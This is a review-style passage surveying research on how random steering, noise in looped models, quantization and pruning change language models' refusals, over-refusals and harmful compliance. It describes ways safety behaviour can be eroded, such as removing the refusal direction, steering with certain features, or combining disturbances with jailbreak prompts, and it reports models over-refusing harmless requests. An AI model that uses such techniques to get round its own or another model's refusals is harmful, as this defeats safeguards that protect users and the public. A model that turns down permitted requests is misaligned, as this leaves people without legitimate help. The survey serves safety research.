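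It is also unclear how much the disturbance itself contributes. Lederman and Mahowald asked undisturbed models for a word in several ways and measured the probability of "apple". For Qwen, it was 97% when they told the model to name a word, 35% when they asked for any noun and 2.4% when they asked for a random word, so its strong preference for "apple" depends on the wording. Llama showed no such preference. Its most likely responses to the first two requests were "Cloud" and "Mountain", and "apple" had a probability of 0.01% or less. Yet "apple" was still Llama's most common wrong guess about an injected thought, so a general preference for the word can't be the whole explanation.

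With the full injection prompt but no injection, the probability of "apple" in Qwen never rose above 0.014% at any layer. Lederman and Mahowald take this to mean that the prompt doesn't simply elicit the word. But an undisturbed model answers that it detects nothing, so there is no reason to expect it to compute the name of a thought. A more informative test would start the undisturbed model's answer with "Yes, I detect a thought about" and look at the next word. If that word is also "apple", the disturbance only leads the model to answer "yes", and "apple" is its ordinary guess.

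## Does noise or random steering make a model refuse more or less?

In most experiments so far, random disturbances either didn't change how often models refused harmful requests or made refusals somewhat rarer. Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more harmful answers, because in the one study that examined the lost refusals closely, the model had mostly produced broken text or answered something the user hadn't asked.

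Refusal here means declining a request because it is harmful, rather than for lack of knowledge. A disturbance can cause harmful compliance, where the model gives a usable answer to a request it would otherwise refuse, or over-refusal, where it refuses a harmless request. Most of the experiments measured only harmful compliance, so it is hard to tell whether disturbance makes models more likely to comply or just makes their decisions less reliable.

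### From one refusal direction to several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one direction in the residual stream largely controls refusal. They found it by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Suppressing this direction made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, and amplifying it made them refuse harmless ones.

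A single direction doesn't fully account for refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, questions with missing information, and tasks that a language model can't perform. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Removing any one of them from Gemma reversed at most 14.1% of its refusals in a mixed test, but removing a direction computed from all eleven kinds together reversed 81.1%. The eleven directions therefore overlap only partly. In an older Qwen model, removing a single direction reversed up to 73.5%, so the amount of overlap depends on the model.

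Adding a direction, in contrast, had nearly the same effect whichever one Joad and colleagues used. Their test set had 200 prompts, half of them harmful, and the undisturbed model refused half of each kind. With steering, the three models refused over 90% of both kinds in most cases. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. For example, one direction made the model stress that it wasn't human, and another made it cite the law.

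This test set also suits random steering, because refusals could rise or fall for either kind of prompt. As a control, Joad and colleagues steered with randomly chosen features, and the changes were much weaker and had no consistent relation to steering strength. It is therefore easy to make a model refuse everything, but apparently only with a vector related to refusal, so the effect is a result of deliberate steering and not a fallback.

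### A thousand random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, ran the largest test of how random directions affect refusals. They used the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, a public test covering ten kinds of harm, including fraud, malware and disinformation. Without steering, the rate of harmful compliance was 0%. They then added a random direction to the residual stream at one layer, at every prompt and answer token except special markers. They set its length as a fraction of the average activation at that layer, the measure of dose defined in the first section.

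In the February 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers drew 1,000 directions for each model and added each one at the middle layer, at a dose of 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5 for Qwen2.5 7B. Average harmful compliance was 4.6% for Llama and 3.8% for Qwen, and the dose lowered Llama's score on a knowledge test by less than 1%. In Llama, 387 of the 1,000 directions produced harmful answers to at least five of the 100 requests, and in Qwen 313 did, so a few unusual directions can't account for the result.

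The first version, from September 2025, has a much higher headline range of 2% to 27%, mainly because it used larger doses (2.0 for Llama 3 8B and 1.5 for Qwen2.5 7B). At a dose of 2.0, normalization leaves the original content with 45% of its strength, compared with 80% at a dose of 0.75. The first version also used a different Llama model and a layer a third of the way through the network instead of halfway. Average compliance in these conditions was 17% for Llama and 10% for Qwen.

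The headline also gives a range across models and requests instead of an average. Its upper end matches Llama's compliance with requests about malware and hacking, but the same model at the same dose complied with only 6% of the requests for dangerous expert advice. The revised averages are a better guide to what a modest disturbance does.

### What counted as safe

Another language model, Qwen3-8B, labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. Its instructions were to label all incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical answers as safe, even if they mentioned something harmful. This is a reasonable way to estimate harmful compliance, since nonsense doesn't help anyone commit a crime, but it doesn't show how often the models still refused. When Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 17% of the time, the other 83% could have been refusals, broken text or a mixture of the two.

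The rule also explains why compliance can fall again at higher doses. On a single request about building a weapon, Falcon 3 7B complied most often at a dose of 1.0, for 4% of the random directions. Llama 3 8B reached 8% only at a dose of 2.0. Past a certain point, higher doses damage the text so much that the judge counts it as safe. The model then appears to get safer on a graph of compliance against dose because it can no longer write properly.

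Korznikov and colleagues had people check 100 answers from Llama 3.1 8B that the judge had labelled unsafe. Six were actually safe, and correcting for this error rate would only lower the 4.6% to about 4.3%. The researchers didn't run the same check on answers labelled safe. If the judge missed some harmful answers, the true rate is higher.

### How a meaningless vector can cancel a refusal

Some random directions happen to point against refusal, but their effect along the refusal direction seems too small to explain much by itself. As the first section showed, random directions barely overlap with any chosen direction. At a dose of 0.75, a random direction typically changes Llama 3.1 8B's activation along the refusal direction by about 1.2% of the activation's length.

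Korznikov and colleagues tested vectors that have a meaning by steering Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, the tool described in the previous section. These features raised compliance by 2 to 4 percentage points more than random directions did under the same conditions. Steering with one of the most effective features, which stood for "brand identity", made the model give harmful answers to 49 of the 100 requests.

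Yet the 30 most effective features had an average cosine of only 0.027 with the refusal direction. The seven values the paper prints range from −0.022 to 0.024, about what random vectors would give. These features therefore don't seem to work by cancelling the refusal direction. But the comparison used only one refusal direction, so the features could still overlap with one of the others that Joad and colleagues found.

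Another possibility is that disturbance makes the decision noisier. Suppose a model refuses when some internal score is above zero, and random pushes change this score by amounts that average out to zero. If a harmful request has a score 1.7 standard deviations above zero, about 4.5% of the pushes will take it below zero, and the model will comply. That is close to the rates Korznikov and colleagues measured, even though these pushes don't favor compliance overall.

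In that case, a harmless request with a score 1.7 standard deviations below zero would be refused equally often. If disturbance favoured compliance, refusals of harmless requests should instead stay rare. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it used only harmful requests, all of which the undisturbed models refused, so the refusal rate could only go down. Adding 100 harmless requests would have made it much easier to tell the explanations apart.

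A direction that produced a harmful answer in one category was barely more likely than average to do so in another, so the directions also did not turn off refusal in general. One would expect this if steering along each direction changes only the few decisions it happens to affect most.

### A random change with almost no effect

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025), which rotated activations instead of adding vectors to them, seems to contradict these results. Vu and Nguyen chose a plane in activation space that contains the refusal direction and rotated the part of each activation that lies in that plane. Changing the angle moved models from refusal to compliance and back. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

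The difference in the size of the changes is probably enough to explain this. The part of a 4,096-number vector that lies in a random plane is typically √(2/4,096), or about 2.2%, of the vector's length. Rotating that part by 180° changes the vector by twice as much, about 4.4%. Vu and Nguyen applied the rotation before every attention and feed-forward sublayer, so the effects could add up, but each change was still less than a tenth of the size of those in the *Rogue Scalpel* experiments. Their method also rotated only activations that pointed towards the chosen direction, or about half of them if the direction is random.

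So the random-plane result shows that most of these models still refuse under small random disturbances, which fits the flat regions described in the first section. It doesn't show that refusal is robust to random disturbances in general.

### Two kinds of looped model

The most detailed evidence on fresh noise comes from Olszowiec and colleagues' October 2026 study of looped models. These models reuse the same layers several times for each token, which gives them more computation without more weights to store. The study covered eight models of two designs, each with about 1 to 3.5 billion parameters.

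In a *carry loop*, the prompt enters only at the start, and each later pass works only on the state that the previous pass produced. The study had five such models, four versions of Ouro and one called LoopUS. In a *re-read loop*, the model starts from a random state and receives the prompt again at every pass. Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo work this way.

Olszowiec and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the state at the start of the loop and reported the noise's size relative to the length of that state. In Ouro, the starting state consists of the vectors for the prompt's tokens, so the noise damages the model's only copy of the prompt. In the re-read models, the starting state is already random and contains nothing about the prompt. The researchers added no noise to the tokens that either kind of model generated.

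The paper is inconsistent about which positions in the prompt the noise affected. The main text says only the last one, but the formula in the appendix covers every position. The appendix is probably right, because the noisy models misread words in the middle of their prompts, which would be odd if the noise had affected only the last position.

The safety tests used 300 prompts. Two sets of mostly harmful requests supplied 100 each, and the other 100 came from a collection of real chats that includes attempts to get around a model's safeguards. An answer counted as a refusal if its first 400 characters contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

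### Lost refusals in Ouro

Ouro-2.6B refused 66% of the safety prompts without noise and 67% with noise of the same norm as the state, although the wording of its answers changed considerably. Such changes mostly build up as the answer goes on. With noise at a quarter of the state's norm, the noisy and normal runs of the Ouro models agreed on the first token for 92 to 98% of prompts, but after 100 tokens they agreed at only 26 to 48% of positions. A refusal usually starts in the first few words, so the noise has less time to disrupt it.

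When the added noise was twice as long as the state, Ouro-1.4B refused 25% of the safety prompts, down from 73% without noise. The larger Ouro-2.6B's refusal rate fell less, from 66% to 57%.

The researchers then examined the noisy answers that stayed on topic but no longer contained a refusal phrase:

| Model | Safety prompts | Answers examined | Followed the harmful request | Answered a different, harmless request | Unfinished reasoning | Other |
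|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 300 | 73 | 12 | 24 | 25 | 12 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 300 | 21 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 200 | 27 | 6 | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 200 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

For Ouro-1.4B, only 12 of the 73 changed answers followed the harmful request. In twice as many, the model misread the request as a harmless one, or made up a harmless one, and answered that instead. For example, when the larger Ouro was asked how to manufacture an accident, one noisy run explained how to carry out an audit. In another case, a request for a racist statement became a request for a statement in Urdu. A model has no reason to refuse a question about audits, so these answers are not failures of refusal.

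Another 25 answers opened with reasoning about the request but hit the 128-token limit before reaching a conclusion, and some of them might have ended in refusals. The table also leaves out broken or irrelevant answers, which must account for about half of the lost refusals. A fall from 73% to 25% means about 144 fewer refusals among 300 answers, and only 73 answers were on topic without a refusal.

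Ouro-1.4B thus complied harmfully in 12 of 300 cases, or 4%. This is close to the average rates for random directions in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but the similarity may well be a coincidence, since the models and disturbances were different and the noise in Ouro was several times larger relative to the activations. In the other three Ouro models, the rate was between 1% and 3%.

### More refusals from less reasoning

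Refusals became *more* common in Ouro-Thinking, the two reasoning-tuned versions of Ouro. These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, but noise with twice the state's length made them mostly skip this step and open with a short refusal. Refusal rates rose to 42% for the smaller model and 82% for the larger one, according to the paper's main text. A table in the appendix gives 59% for the larger model, up from 21% without noise. The 82% and 59% figures may cover different sets of prompts.

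The scoring provides a simpler explanation for the rise in measured refusals than a tendency to fall back on refusal when disturbed. Without noise, the Thinking models began almost all their answers with reasoning. The keyword rules covered only the first 400 characters, where the model was often still discussing the request, so any later refusal didn't count. When noise made the model skip its reasoning, the refusal moved to the beginning, where the rules could detect it.

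The starting rates of 15% and 21% are therefore probably too low, and the rise is at least partly a measurement artefact. To find out how much of it is real, Olszowiec and colleagues would need to let the undisturbed models finish and score their final answers. The change in style seems real, though it went the other way in the standard Ouro-1.4B, which began 22% of its answers with reasoning under noise, up from 2%. Noise thus moved both kinds of model away from their usual behaviour, and its effect on the refusal count depended on what that behaviour was.

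### When the prompt disappears

When the noise was four times the state's length, refusals nearly vanished in every carry model, and so did sensible answers of any kind. Between 46% and 89% of the answers were broken, and most of the rest were fluent but unrelated to the prompt. One noisy Ouro model responded to a harmful request with a Python program that checks for palindromes, and another wrote about the needs of children with autism. The Thinking models reasoned confidently about problems that were not in the prompt.

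Olszowiec and colleagues call this "prompt amnesia". The models seem to return to base rates, since their text resembles common kinds of training material. They could still sometimes write fluently because the noise affected only the prompt, not the tokens they were writing. Refusal disappears in this state simply because the model no longer has access to any request to refuse.

The noise may not have completely erased the information, however. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, noise four times as long as a word's vector moves that vector by only about 9% of its length along any given direction. If the vectors for different words are reasonably far apart, comparing each noisy vector with the model's stored ones could still identify most of the words. The network never needed to do this in training, so it failed to use information that was probably still there.

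The Ouro models also became more confident as their answers broke down. When the disturbance was at least four times the state's length, the average probability of their top token rose from about 0.8 to around 0.9. Monitoring such a model for signs of uncertainty would therefore miss the failure.

### Why the re-read models were unaffected

Noise fifty times as long as the starting state had almost no effect on the three re-read models, whose rates of refusal and broken text stayed close to normal. The test was much easier for them than for the carry models. The re-read models are trained to reach an answer from a random starting point, so adding noise there mostly gives them a different random starting point. They also reread the prompt at every pass, and the noise did not damage it. Olszowiec and colleagues give much the same explanation.

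A fairer comparison would add the noise to the copy of the prompt that these models re-read. Re-reading might help the model average out the noise if each pass received new noise, but it might not help if the noise was the same every time.

These models also rarely refused before any disturbance. Parcae and Rec-OLMo, which are base models without safety training, each refused about 1% of the safety prompts, and Huginn refused 7%. The study therefore can't show whether a re-read design would protect the refusals of a model that normally refuses most harmful requests.

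Huginn is still useful because Olszowiec and colleagues counted changes in both directions. At the two highest noise levels, Huginn lost 14 of the 90 refusals it had given without noise and gained 15 among its 1,260 other answers. Counting only the original refusals would have shown a 16% loss, although the overall refusal rate stayed at 7%. The 4.6% and 3.8% from random directions can't establish a drift towards compliance because those tests used only requests that the model refused to begin with.

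Individual examples from Ouro also show decisions flipping back and forth. Ouro-2.6B refused to write a guide to spreading fake news without noise, complied when the noise was half as long as the state, and refused again when it was twice that. A little noise also removed an over-refusal by Ouro-1.4B, which had declined to comment on a harmless statement about looking after one's mental health but agreed with it once the noise was added.

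### Fewer over-refusals, weaker defences

A model can also lose some of its resistance without showing it on ordinary harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods meant to reduce over-refusal in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The methods mostly worked, and most did little harm to fluency. The versions in their main comparison were also designed to preserve refusals of truly harmful requests. On ordinary harmful requests, the share of safe answers changed by −10 to +5 percentage points.

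The results were worse when Goyal and Daumé put jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards, before the same requests. Steering lowered the share of safe answers in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 percentage points. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share fell from 55% to between 25% and 36%.

These vectors are designed to push towards compliance, so their effect is not evidence of a fallback, but it does fit the idea that a model refuses when a refusal score is above a threshold. A plain harmful request scores far above the threshold, so a modest push doesn't change the outcome. A jailbreak prompt brings the score close to the threshold, where the same push can change it. If this is right, random disturbances should also do more damage under jailbreak prompts than on plain requests. Korznikov and colleagues used plain requests, so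 their averages may understate the risk when a user is trying to jailbreak a disturbed model.

### Does refusal or fluency fail first?

Refusal can fail while a model still writes well. Harmful answers from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 were counted only if they were coherent, and they appeared at levels of disturbance that hardly affected Llama's knowledge. But this happened on only a small share of requests, so the results don't show that refusal as a whole broke down before fluency.

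Ouro-1.4B comes closest to a general loss of refusal before fluency. With noise at twice the state's length, 29% of its answers to the safety prompts were broken, up from 2%. If none of the broken answers counted as refusals, the model refused in about 35% of its readable answers, compared with about 74% without noise. That is a large drop, even if some of it comes from misread prompts. For Ouro-2.6B, the same calculation gives a much smaller drop, from 68% to 61%, and only 6% of its answers were broken. It lost most of its refusals and its fluency together, when the noise was somewhere between two and four times the state's length.

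A model can also keep producing refusal phrases after it stops writing coherently. When Vu and Nguyen rotated all activations in the plane that contains the refusal direction, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B often wrote incoherent text, but refusal phrases still turned up in it. The prompts were in English, yet the phrases appeared in various languages in Llama and mainly in Chinese in Qwen. The rotation acted on refusal directly, so it may have produced some of these phrases itself. Still, a keyword count would score such a model as perfectly safe, even though the model can no longer explain a refusal.

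Whether refusals or coherent text fail first depends on the model and on what the disturbance damages. Noise on the prompt can remove the reason to refuse while leaving the model able to write. Rotating the refusal plane can instead preserve the refusal phrases but make the text around them incoherent. As random disturbance grows, refusals usually hold at first, then become unreliable while most of the text is still readable, and finally disappear as the model stops understanding the prompt. Harmful compliance is most likely in the middle of this range, because a model has to understand a harmful request to carry it out.

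## What do quantization and pruning do to refusals and honesty?

Compression can make a model refuse less or more, depending on the model, the method and the particular compressed copy. One study compared 4-bit rounding with random changes of the same size and found that the random changes had almost no effect on refusals on average. The shifts it found after rounding therefore seem to come from specific rounding errors rather than a general response to damage. There is less evidence on honesty, but none of it suggests that compression makes models deceptive.

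### How compression chooses its errors

Quantization usually treats weights in small groups, such as 64 neighbours in a matrix. A simple version divides the range between the group's smallest and largest weights into 2^b − 1 equal steps, where *b* is the number of bits, and rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value. If the weights in a group run from −0.35 to 0.70, the allowed values are 1.05/15 = 0.07 apart at 4 bits and 1.05/7 = 0.15 apart at 3 bits:

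| Original weight | At 4 bits | At 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

Rounding can move two similar weights in opposite directions, and at 3 bits the smallest weight here changes sign. A single large weight also makes the rounding coarser for the whole group. If the largest weight were 1.75, the 4-bit values would be 0.14 apart, almost as far apart as the 3-bit values in the table.

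Errors in the weights stay the same from run to run, unlike fresh noise, but methods that also round activations can make the total error vary. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested one such method, LLM.int8(). Changing only which questions a model processed together changed 0.8 to 6.4% of its answers. With NF4, a 4-bit format that rounds only the weights, at most 0.4% of answers changed.

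Simple rounding doesn't take into account the text the model will read, but two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, run calibration text through the model and use the results to choose the rounded values. Some pruning methods also use calibration text. Wanda scores each weight's importance by multiplying its absolute value by the norm of the input it receives on that text, |W_ij|·‖X_j‖. A weight of 0.1 with an input norm of 10 scores 1.0, so it can be kept when a weight of 0.5 with an input norm of 1, which scores 0.5, is removed.

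Quantization and pruning methods try to reproduce the original model's computation on ordinary text. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that this objective does not specifically reward preserving refusals. If the calibration text has few harmful requests, a method can damage weights that matter mainly for refusal and still score well on its objective.

Trained networks also cancel part of the rounding error. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026), Chen, Beyer and colleagues rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits. On web text, the residual stream at the last layer then differed from the original by about 15% of its length. Rounding a copy with random, untrained weights produced nearly the same relative error in the weights, but the final difference was 6.7 times as large. In the trained model, the error each layer adds tends to point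 against the error it receives. Removing this cancellation in the middle layers almost tripled the final error.

A dose of 0.15 is well below the 0.5 and 0.75 at which random directions produced some harmful answers in the previous section. The comparison is rough because rounding disturbs every layer and every token.

### A test against random errors

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) examines whether rounding changes refusals because of the particular errors it introduces or whether any change of that size would have the same effect. Kaya tested three chat models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, in two settings. In the first, the model continued a reply to a harmful request after Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. In the second, the model wrote its entire reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts. Another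 language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

Quantization to 4 bits shifted two of the three models, in opposite directions. After a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of replies, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting.

Kaya then made fake rounding errors of the same size for the two models that had shifted. One version reversed the sign of every real error. Three shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, and three replaced them with Gaussian noise. The table gives the change in compliance in percentage points, including results for other formats:

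| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| The same errors, sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled or Gaussian errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| MXFP4, another 4-bit format | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M, a format for the program llama.cpp | −1.2 | +2.5 |

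Both averages in the third row, where a fallback should show up, are close to zero. Averaging the first two rows gives another check, because it isolates the part of the response that doesn't depend on the sign of the errors. The first section showed that any shared drift must come from this part. The average is +1.6 points for Qwen and −3.3 for Llama.

Kaya's 95% interval for the Llama figure runs from −6.6 to 0.0, so this model may have a modest general tendency to comply less when something disturbs its weights. The tests with random errors leave this uncertain, because Llama's three shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points but its three Gaussian versions averaged +2.5.

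The shifts grew almost in proportion to the size of the real error. At half its normal size, the error lowered Llama's compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 points but hardly changed the likelihood Llama gave to ordinary replies. A developer who checked only perplexity would probably miss the drop in compliance.

The size of Qwen's shift is less certain than its direction. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, which gave a rise of 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4). The judge more often counted a reply as safe when the length limit cut it off just as it began to comply.

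### When quality holds but refusals fall

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger losses. The study looked for compressed models that still write well but refuse less, among 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. These included the uncompressed or least compressed version of each model, versions at several compression levels in GGUF (the file format that llama.cpp uses), and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions.

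Kadadekar measured quality by similarity to reference answers, using the BERTScore and ROUGE-L metrics, and by coherence. The safety tests covered refusals of harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. A version counted as a "hidden danger" if its quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline while refusals fell by at least 10. Nine versions met this definition, and a tenth missed it only because its quality fell slightly more:

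| Format | Versions compared with a baseline | Hidden or nearly hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals, according to a judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, about 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, about 4 bits (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, about 3 bits | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, about 2 bits | 6 | 2 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

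The most extreme case was the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusals fell by 68.2 points while its BERTScore rose by 8.5. Refusals fell by 12.3 points in the GPTQ version of Mistral 7B. Qwen2.5 1.5B lost both quality and refusals under AWQ and GPTQ, so an ordinary quality test would have revealed a problem.

The loss of 68.2 points can't come from the judge model's scores, which changed by at most 51.4 points for any GPTQ version. It presumably comes from the study's other measure, a search for refusal phrases. That search could miss more refusals in the versions that lost the most, because their remaining refusals opened in more varied ways. The 3-bit version in the table counts as a hidden danger because it lost 13.6 points, but the judged changes at 3 bits were no larger than 8.2 points. Even so, different wording can't easily explain judged changes of more than 50 points.

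Differences in software might explain part of the gap between formats, because Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ versions in others. Running the uncompressed models in each of these programs would show how much the software matters.

Abbas and colleagues measured how refusal detection affected their results in eight models with under 2 billion parameters. Their first phrase search found only a third of the refusals that human annotators had identified in a sample, partly because one model family wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe. With a corrected search, refusals of harmful requests fell by an average of 4.7 points when the models were quantized to 4 bits. After using the human labels to adjust for the search's errors, they estimated that refusals fell by 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points.

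This is the best evidence here for a general loss of safety, but it is weak. Non-refusals rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none, but three of the four belong to the same family, SmolLM2. The adjustment also assumes that the detector errs equally often before and after quantization. A difference of 2.6 points in the relevant error rate would be enough to remove the rise in harmful compliance.

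### The danger of pooling models

Kadadekar also asked whether quality scores could predict safety. Each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. A correlation pooled across models would hide this difference, which Kadadekar calls an instance of Simpson's paradox.

In the classic form of the paradox, pooling reverses a relationship that holds in every group. Suppose compression raises model A's quality from 60% to 62% and lowers its refusal rate from 50% to 45%, while model B's quality rises from 80% to 82% and its refusal rate falls from 90% to 85%. If we pool the four results, higher quality goes with more refusals, because B has higher quality and refuses more than A.

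Kadadekar's data are different because the individual models' correlations don't share a direction that pooling could reverse. The split is also weak evidence that models respond differently. If quality and safety were unrelated and each model's correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, all six correlations would have the same sign only about 3% of the time (2/64), so about 35 of the 36 combinations would split by chance. The individual versions that wrote well but refused much less are better evidence that a quality score can't replace a safety test.

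### The refusal direction after compression

One explanation for why compressed models refuse less often is that compression moves or erases the direction in the residual stream that largely controls refusal. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each compressed model, they computed candidate directions at many layers and token positions and chose the one that controlled refusal best.

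In every compressed model, a single direction still controlled refusal. Removing it made the model comply with more harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The best direction came from a different layer or token position than in the original model in four of five pruned models, but in none of four quantized ones. Its cosine similarity with the original direction ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 after pruning and was at least 0.99 after quantization.

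Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this explains why quantized models are safer than pruned ones. But their procedure selects one direction from many candidates, so a small change in the scores could lead it to select a direction from another position, even if every candidate had barely changed. Directions from different positions may have been quite different before pruning too. In the one pruned model where the position stayed the same, the cosine similarity was 0.90. Comparing directions at matching positions would show how far pruning moves them.

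The change in safety also varied. Pruning half of Llama 2's weights by size alone raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 16% to 60%, but Wanda, at the same level of pruning, raised it only to 17%. (A request succeeded if the answer contained no refusal phrase, so broken text could count as a success.)

To repair the pruned models, Chhabra and Khalili strengthened the original refusal direction *r* in the outputs of one layer by changing the layer's weights *W* to W + α·r·rᵀW, with α at 0.01 or 0.02. The models then complied with 17 to 41% fewer plain harmful requests, and their general accuracy changed little. Some of these reductions are tiny in absolute terms. One Llama 3 model complied with only 1 in 100 requests before the repair, so its reported reduction of 18.4% amounts to less than one answer.

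Later work shows that a quantized model can stop refusing even when its refusal direction barely changes. In Kadadekar's study, the cosine similarity between the directions before and after quantization stayed above 0.97 in every model tested, including those whose refusals collapsed. Kaya measured how far rounding moved activations along the refusal direction. Rounding moved them as expected in both Qwen and Llama, but it also did so in settings where the models' behaviour didn't change.

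Heavy pruning can reduce harmful compliance just by making the model's answers incoherent. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorted answers to harmful requests into refusals, coherent compliance and incoherent text. Behaviour changed sharply when Wanda pruning removed between 30% and 50% of the weights. At the 50% level, compliance fell because many more answers were incoherent. With 4-bit quantization, 33.9% of the answers were refusals and only 1.9% were incoherent.

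### More refusals of harmless requests

Kadadekar's study defined a category for over-refusal but listed no model version in it. This is weak evidence that quantized models don't refuse harmless requests, because the category required quality to fall by at least 5 points and the refusal tests used only harmful requests.

Abbas and colleagues tested this with 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests with alarming wording. On average, refusals hardly changed, going from 18.6% to 19.1% at 4 bits. The average hid significant changes in four models:

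| Model | Change in refusals of safe prompts | Change in non-refusals of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +22.4 points | −1.0 point |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +5.2 points | +0.4 points |
| SmolLM2 360M | −7.2 points | +9.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −15.2 points | +0.8 points |

After quantization, SmolLM2 refused both safe and harmful prompts less often, as if its threshold for refusing had risen. The smaller Qwen model refused many more safe prompts without becoming noticeably safer. The larger Qwen model stopped refusing many safe prompts and still refused almost as many harmful ones. However, it had refused 99.8% of harmful requests before quantization, so its threshold could rise a long way before those refusals disappeared.

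The drop in Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts also partly reflects over-refusal. Kaya found that the 4-bit version's refusal rate rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, but barely changed on plain safe requests. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on the jailbreak-style harmless requests fell by 8.6 points.

Coarser rounding can make models refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) left the weights alone and rounded the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens. No number of bits was safe for every model. At 4 bits, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on a set of harmful requests while its perplexity rose by only 3%, but Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 kept nearly all of theirs until rounding reached 2 bits. Qwen2.5 7B's refusals collapsed at 6 bits, but its perplexity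 rose 1,803-fold, so many of the answers counted as compliance were probably broken text.

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models partly to the outlier problem in the rounding example. If a few channels of the keys or values have a very wide range, the shared rounding steps become too coarse for the other channels. At 4 bits, a channel with a tenth of the full range spans only one and a half steps, so rounding can erase a signal that refusals depend on.

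When quantized to 2 bits, Yi 9B refused 85.2% of safe prompts, up from 2.0%, but lost 54.9% of its refusals of unsafe ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model lost the ability to tell the two apart. That loss alone should make it refuse both at the same rate, but Yi seems to have refused safe prompts more often. The difference might come from broken text that was mislabelled.

### Flips behind a steady average

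Quantization can change many of a model's answers without changing its average score. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores 75% before and after quantization, with 15% of its answers going from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 4-bit rounding changed Qwen3-32B's most likely next token at 8 to 13% of positions, while its average accuracy on six tests fell by only 0.43 points.

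Safety labels are similarly unstable. Kaya found that 8-bit rounding changed the label on 3 to 10% of forced-start replies without significantly changing the overall rate of harmful content. Random variation between runs wasn't the cause, because the uncompressed Qwen2.5 and Llama models produced identical text when run twice on 100 prompts. Many of the replies whose labels changed were close to the line between complying and refusing, where one different early token can decide the outcome.

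Some flips are what we would expect from a slightly worse model. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) compared quantized models with a baseline that replaces just enough of the original model's answers with random guesses to match the quantized model's accuracy. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 65% to 61%, for example, the baseline replaces (0.65 − 0.61)/(0.65 − 0.25), or a tenth, of the answers. Changing the order of the options flipped the two quantized models' answers no more often than this baseline predicted.

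The baseline did not explain a growing preference for certain answer positions. At 4 bits, the study's measure of this preference was 0.53 in the smaller model, compared with a predicted 0.06. Quantization seems to actively shift models toward certain positions, but the direction varies by model. Of the eight models Abbas and colleagues tested, 4-bit quantization made five choose the first option more often and three choose it less often.

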